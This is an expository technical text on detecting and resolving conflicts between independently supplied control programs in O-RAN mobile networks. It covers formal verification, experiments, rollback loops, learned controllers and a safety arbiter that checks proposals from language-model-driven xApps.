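In a mobile network, many separately written controllers can act on the same equipment. An Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) lets an operator combine base stations and control software from different companies. Programs called xApps set a base station's transmission power, divide its radio capacity among users or decide which cell serves a phone. xApps run in cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while slower programs called rApps handle longer-term tasks. Some xApps follow written rules, and others are learned components. Different companies may supply them, so no one team designs them to work together.

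### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN specifications distinguish three types of conflict. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) explains each type and describes how software could detect it.

In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter to different values. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2024) gives the example of one xApp that raises transmission power to increase data speeds while another lowers it to save energy. Only the latest command has an effect, so the program that sent the earlier one may misjudge what its command achieved. Software can detect the conflict in advance by comparing each new command with those still in force.

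In an indirect conflict, the programs set different parameters that affect the same part of the network's behaviour. For example, an energy-saving program may lower a cell's power, which makes phones leave it, while a load-balancing program changes an offset to make phones prefer that cell. Both changes move the boundary at which phones switch cells, which can swing back and forth as each program reacts to the other. Software can detect such a conflict in advance only if it has a list of which parameters affect the same behaviour. The list can come from the operator or the standards, or the software can learn it by monitoring the network's performance.

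An implicit conflict is one whose cause is hard to observe. For instance, a program that improves service for one group of users may disturb another program that tries to reduce how often phones switch cells. Adamczyk and Kliks conclude that software can detect such conflicts only after performance has dropped. Formal proofs also have difficulty with these conflicts, because they cover only the dependences that someone has written into the model.

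### Verifying one loop

Software engineers often divide a control program into four steps: monitor the system, analyse whether it needs a change, plan the change and execute it. The pattern is called MAPE-K, after the initials of the four steps and the store of knowledge they share about the system and its goals.

In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) verified such a loop for a network of 15 battery-powered sensors at KU Leuven. The loop adjusts the sensors' transmission power and the routes their data take to keep average data loss at or below 10 per cent while using as little energy as possible. In each 9.5-minute cycle, it has up to 8 minutes to estimate the results of 216 possible settings by simulation. If no setting meets the goals, the sensors transmit at full power and send their data by every route.

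The designers model each step as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. The model checker Uppaal then searches the possible runs of these automata and can establish, for example, that the loop never gets stuck and eventually executes every planned step. The sensors' controller runs the checked automata directly, so nobody has to translate them into ordinary code.

During this check, stubs (simple stand-ins) replace the sensors and everything else outside the loop. Weyns and Iftikhar limit their guarantees to the behaviour that the stubs exercise and exclude systems whose parts pursue their own goals, so the proof does not cover a second control loop.

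The loop's analysis step calls for a new adaptation whenever the settings differ from those the loop last applied. Suppose a second loop of the same design reduces the power to extend battery life. The first loop detects the change and raises the power again, which the second loop then detects in turn. Both loops pass their checks, because neither gets stuck and each executes everything it plans, but the power keeps changing. An engineer could find the problem by checking whether the power ever settles in a combined model of the two automata. But if each loop has 216 settings to choose from, the combined model has 46,656 pairs of choices.

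### Experiments with rule-based programs

Three recent experiments measured what happens when two kinds of xApp run together. All the xApps followed written rules, so the results don't show how learned programs behave.

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, used a real 5G base station and three phones. The base station had two slices, which are virtual networks that each receive a share of its capacity. One xApp favoured a priority slice by giving it the average of its share of the phones and an equal share of the capacity. The other always divided the capacity equally.

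With one phone in each slice, both formulas gave the priority slice 50 per cent. When a third phone joined that slice after a minute, the first formula gave it (2/3 + 1/2)/2, or 58 per cent, while the second still gave it 50 per cent. Each xApp sent new commands every 10 seconds, so without conflict handling the allocation kept changing.

The researchers made ten runs without conflict handling and ten with it. With conflict handling, the average standard deviation of download speed within a run fell by 78 per cent, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Every run with conflict handling was steadier than every run without it. The average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but this increase is small compared with the differences between runs.

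The conflict handler always rejected the equal-division program's command when the two programs disagreed. Switching that program off would probably have had a similar effect, so the test shows that a fixed priority can stop an oscillation but not that the priority was a good one. The size of the oscillation is also unexplained. In one run without conflict handling, the highest data speed of the phone in the ordinary slice was about 2.4 times the lowest, although the two formulas give that slice 42 and 50 per cent of the capacity, a difference of only a fifth. Repeatedly changing the allocation may itself have disrupted the connection.

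In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) combined programs that work at different levels. A slicing xApp starts three slices with shares of 34, 33 and 33 per cent. When a slice uses less than half of its starting share, the xApp moves a quarter of that share into a pool. It can then give five percentage points from the pool to a slice that has run out. A scheduling xApp guarantees one phone in each slice 40 per cent of the whole cell's capacity.

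The slicing program can never allocate more than 100 per cent, because everything it adds to one slice comes from the pool. This is easy to prove for the program alone. But the scheduler's three guarantees add up to 120 per cent, so the proof does not rule out over-allocation in the cell once both programs are running.

In a 17-minute run with five phones, a detector recorded 147 cases in which a phone's guarantee exceeded its slice's share, which Sinha and colleagues label direct conflicts. It also recorded 49 cases they label indirect, in which the guarantees together exceeded the cell's capacity, and 11 they label implicit, in which a slice's share changed repeatedly. By the definitions given earlier, the 147 cases would arguably be indirect as well, because the two programs set different parameters.

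These numbers do not measure how common such conflicts are in practice. A slice's share could never exceed 39 per cent, so a guarantee of 40 per cent broke the limit every time. The detector also ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The 11 repeated changes may have come from varying traffic rather than any conflict. Sinha and colleagues point out these limitations, and they did not measure the effect on users.

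The experiment also shows that a plausible contract, that a slice never uses more than its share, can fail. In the first 150 control cycles, estimated use exceeded the share in 39 per cent of cases because this base station treated the share as a weight rather than a strict limit.

### Predicting a conflict from separate tests

Testing every combination of programs would take far too long, so Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, tried to predict the result from separate tests. They run each xApp alone and record how often the network has each capacity allocation, download speed and amount of data waiting to be sent. They then average the records, giving program i the weight

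(1/τᵢ) / (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂ + …)

where τᵢ is the time between its commands. A command stays in force until the next one arrives, so a faster program has more influence. If one program acts every 2 seconds and another every 10, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

When two programs have the same cycle length, the result also depends on their relative timing. If one always acts 0.2 seconds before the other in a one-second cycle, its commands are in force only a fifth of the time, so the weights have to be 0.2 and 0.8 instead of equal.

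The researchers tested the method on an emulated network with three users. An energy-saving xApp lowered the capacity allocation in small steps, and a second xApp raised it in small steps to increase data speeds. The table shows the largest gap between the predicted and measured distributions, in percentage points. A gap of 9 for speed means the predicted share of time below any given speed was off by at most 9 points.

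| Energy saving acts every | Speed program acts every | Allocation | Download speed | Waiting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | 21 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 45 | 17 | 26 |
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 29 | 8 | 28 |

The predictions for download speed were fairly good. For waiting data, comparing the predictions with the measurements reveals an effect that did not appear when each program ran alone. In those separate runs, the two distributions of waiting data were never more than 13 points apart. The prediction always lies between them, so a gap of 18 to 28 points between prediction and measurement means that the measured distribution went outside the range of both. The average gap was only 1 to 3 points, so this happened for a narrow range of values.

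The method assumes that each program has little effect on the other's decisions. This was only roughly true here, since each program adjusts an allocation that the other may have just changed. Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that the predictions may get worse when programs affect each other strongly. Learned programs that keep adapting would violate the assumption more clearly.

### Rollback as another control loop

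Conflict handling in O-RAN is mostly rule-based, according to Belter and Głąbowski's *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026). It may suppress an action or restore the earlier settings after performance has dropped. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) calls the monitoring behind this approach "post-action verification". A recovery function that measures performance, undoes a change and measures again is itself a control loop, so it can interfere with the loops it supervises.

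Suppose an energy-saving program switches off a carrier, one of the frequency bands a base station uses, whenever traffic is below a threshold. Some users' connections slow down, so the rollback system switches the carrier on again. Traffic is still below the threshold, so the program switches the carrier off again. This is the same chatter as in an aircraft whose monitor returns control too early. Latching the carrier on would stop the switching, but would also prevent the program from saving energy when it is safe to do so.

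Restoring old settings can also undo another program's change. If one xApp lowers a cell's power from 40 watts to 30, the system saves the value 40 for a possible rollback. If a second xApp then lowers the power to 25 watts to protect a neighbouring cell from interference, rolling back the first change sets the power to 40 watts and removes this protection. *VeraRAN* (Hou and Yang, 2026), a tool that checks network plans before they take effect, therefore treats a rollback as an event that can conflict with changes made at about the same time.

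Some actions, such as moving a running service to another computer, cannot simply be undone. Belter and Głąbowski suggest classifying actions by reversibility before they take effect and preparing a compensating action for each one that has no simple reverse.

If the conflict handler blocks a command without notifying the learned program that sent it, the program may link the resulting performance to a change that never happened. Silent corrections caused a similar problem in the Neural Simplex experiments.

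### Learned programs that adapt to one another

A learned xApp trains on a network whose behaviour depends partly on other xApps. If those are learning too, the network's behaviour changes while the xApp trains, a problem called non-stationarity. The xApp's own updates also change the network's behaviour for the others.

The small-gain condition shows how retraining one program can invalidate an earlier analysis. Suppose program A changes its power by 0.8 units for every unit change in program B's power, and B changes its power by 0.9 units for every unit change in A's. A disturbance shrinks to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of its size in each round, so the pair is stable. If retraining raises B's response to 1.4 units, the product becomes 1.12, and a disturbance grows to about three times its size in ten rounds. A has not changed, and B may perform better than before in a test where A's power is held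 constant.

Engineers could train the programs together so that each learns to allow for the others, but *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) casts doubt on whether competing companies would cooperate in this way. Another approach combines several learned programs into one model, which avoids the conflict but means the programs can no longer be replaced separately. The shielded cars described earlier could learn one after another because written guarantees limited what the cars behind them could do, but xApps generally lack such guarantees.

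*ACCoRD* (2026) resolves conflicts with reinforcement learning instead of fixed priorities. A learned resolver can adjust when the operator installs new programs or conditions change, but it adds another learning loop to the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) still lists non-stationarity among the open problems.

### An arbiter that does not trust the programs

In *xTRUCE* (2026), Xia, Hu and colleagues designed an arbiter whose safety argument does not depend on what the control programs, called xApps, have learned. The xApps submit targets, such as a minimum speed for certain users, and the arbiter calculates the settings for the base stations, which the xApps cannot command themselves. The arbiter may relax the targets, but never the physical limits or the operator's rules.

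The arbiter first minimises the shortfall in the most important class of targets. It then does the same for each lower class without making a higher one worse. Within a class, it minimises the weighted sum of the squared shortfalls. Suppose a cell can deliver 100 megabits per second, the top target is 60, and two equally weighted targets in the next class are 30 and 20. The targets exceed the cell's capacity by 10, so the arbiter provides 60, 25 and 15. The method described earlier for weakening drone requirements could instead take the whole shortfall from one requirement.

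If the calculation takes too long, the arbiter uses a safe action it has already found, repeats its previous action if that is still safe, or applies a conservative baseline. Every action therefore satisfies the modelled limits, whatever the xApps propose, so the operator can replace or retrain an xApp without changing the safety argument.

Xia and colleagues tested the system in simulation with xApps driven by ChatGPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and over the air with a new action every 100 milliseconds. Protected users kept their guaranteed service even when proposals were badly wrong. The arbiter also reports which targets it missed and which limits prevented it from meeting them, so the language models can revise their requests. With this feedback, targets were unmet in 24 to 29 per cent of rounds, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for the alternatives. These repeated revisions form a second,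 slower loop, and there is no proof that they converge.

The guarantee assumes that a safe baseline always exists. If the signal becomes so weak that no setting can give protected users their guaranteed speed, the operator's rules cannot all hold. The calculation also treats interference from other cells as fixed at its last measured value, although the arbiter may be changing those cells' power at the same time. If a signal is 8 times as strong as noise and interference combined, the achievable speed is proportional to log₂(1 + 8) = 3.17. If the combined noise and interference doubles, that figure falls to log₂(1 + 4) = 2.32, which is 27 per cent lower. Limiting how much the power may change per cycle reduces this error but does not remove it.

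### Safe commands in an unsafe order

Compatible commands can still be dangerous if they take effect in the wrong order. For example, before putting a cell to sleep, a controller moves the cell's phones to another cell. Both commands are valid and the final state is safe, but if the sleep command takes effect first, the phones lose their connection.

Hou and Yang examined 177 plans written by a language model with 35 billion parameters. Every command in these plans had passed its own check. A model checker explored the possible delays and orders of events and found that 51 plans could still reach an unsafe state.

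Their software repairs such plans by making one command wait until there is evidence that another has taken effect. The equipment's reply that it has accepted a command is not enough, because the change may come later. In a separate test, all 144 repaired plans passed the check, and 87 per cent of the pairs of actions still needed no fixed order. The software can repair only types of problem for which its designers have written a template, and the system withholds the plan if no template fits. The proofs assume that delays stay within the declared limits.

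### Rechecking the assumptions behind a decision

A decision can also become unsafe after it has passed every check. In an example from Belter and Głąbowski, an energy-saving program decides to switch off a carrier when traffic is low, and a monitor approves the decision. Before the command takes effect, another program predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The first decision rested on an assumption that no longer holds, even though neither program made a mistake.

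Belter and Głąbowski therefore propose storing each decision as d = (a, α, δ). Here a is the action, α is the set of assumptions it needs, and δ describes the resources, rules and other programs it depends on. At time t, the decision is valid if

(the network's state satisfies α) ∧ (the dependencies are still approximately δ)

A monitoring layer rechecks this when conditions change. It can accept, modify, delay or reject the action, or roll it back if it has already taken effect. The choice depends on the programs' priorities, the severity of the conflict, the time available and whether the network can undo the action. In the example, the layer lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off.

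A neural network does not come with a list of its assumptions, so the layer has to construct one. It can use the operator's rules, the state of the mobile network when the decision was made, methods for explaining the neural network's output, and records of how earlier decisions turned out. If information is missing, the layer may at first treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Traffic changes constantly, so a strict version of this rule would reject almost every decision. A looser version would require conditions to stay only approximately the same, but the formal model does not define "approximately".

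The stored assumptions resemble half of a contract because they describe what a decision needs but not what the program guarantees to others. The layer can therefore detect that one program has broken another's assumption, but the model cannot be used to prove in advance that this will never happen. The layer also cannot detect an implicit conflict if the relevant dependence is missing from δ.

The proposal gives an architecture and these definitions, but no safety theorem, implementation or experiment. One open question is whether the checks can run fast enough. If making a decision takes 60 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond control cycle and carrying it out takes 15, only 25 milliseconds remain for all the checks. Belter and Głąbowski suggest doing only simple checks before each action and running deeper analysis in the background, but the delays have yet to be measured.

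Checking also becomes harder as the number of programs grows, because comparing every pair among N control loops takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 loops. A map of their dependencies could reduce this number. But comparing every pair would not have revealed the overbooked cell in the slicing experiment, where any two guarantees needed only 80 per cent of the capacity and all three together needed 120 per cent.
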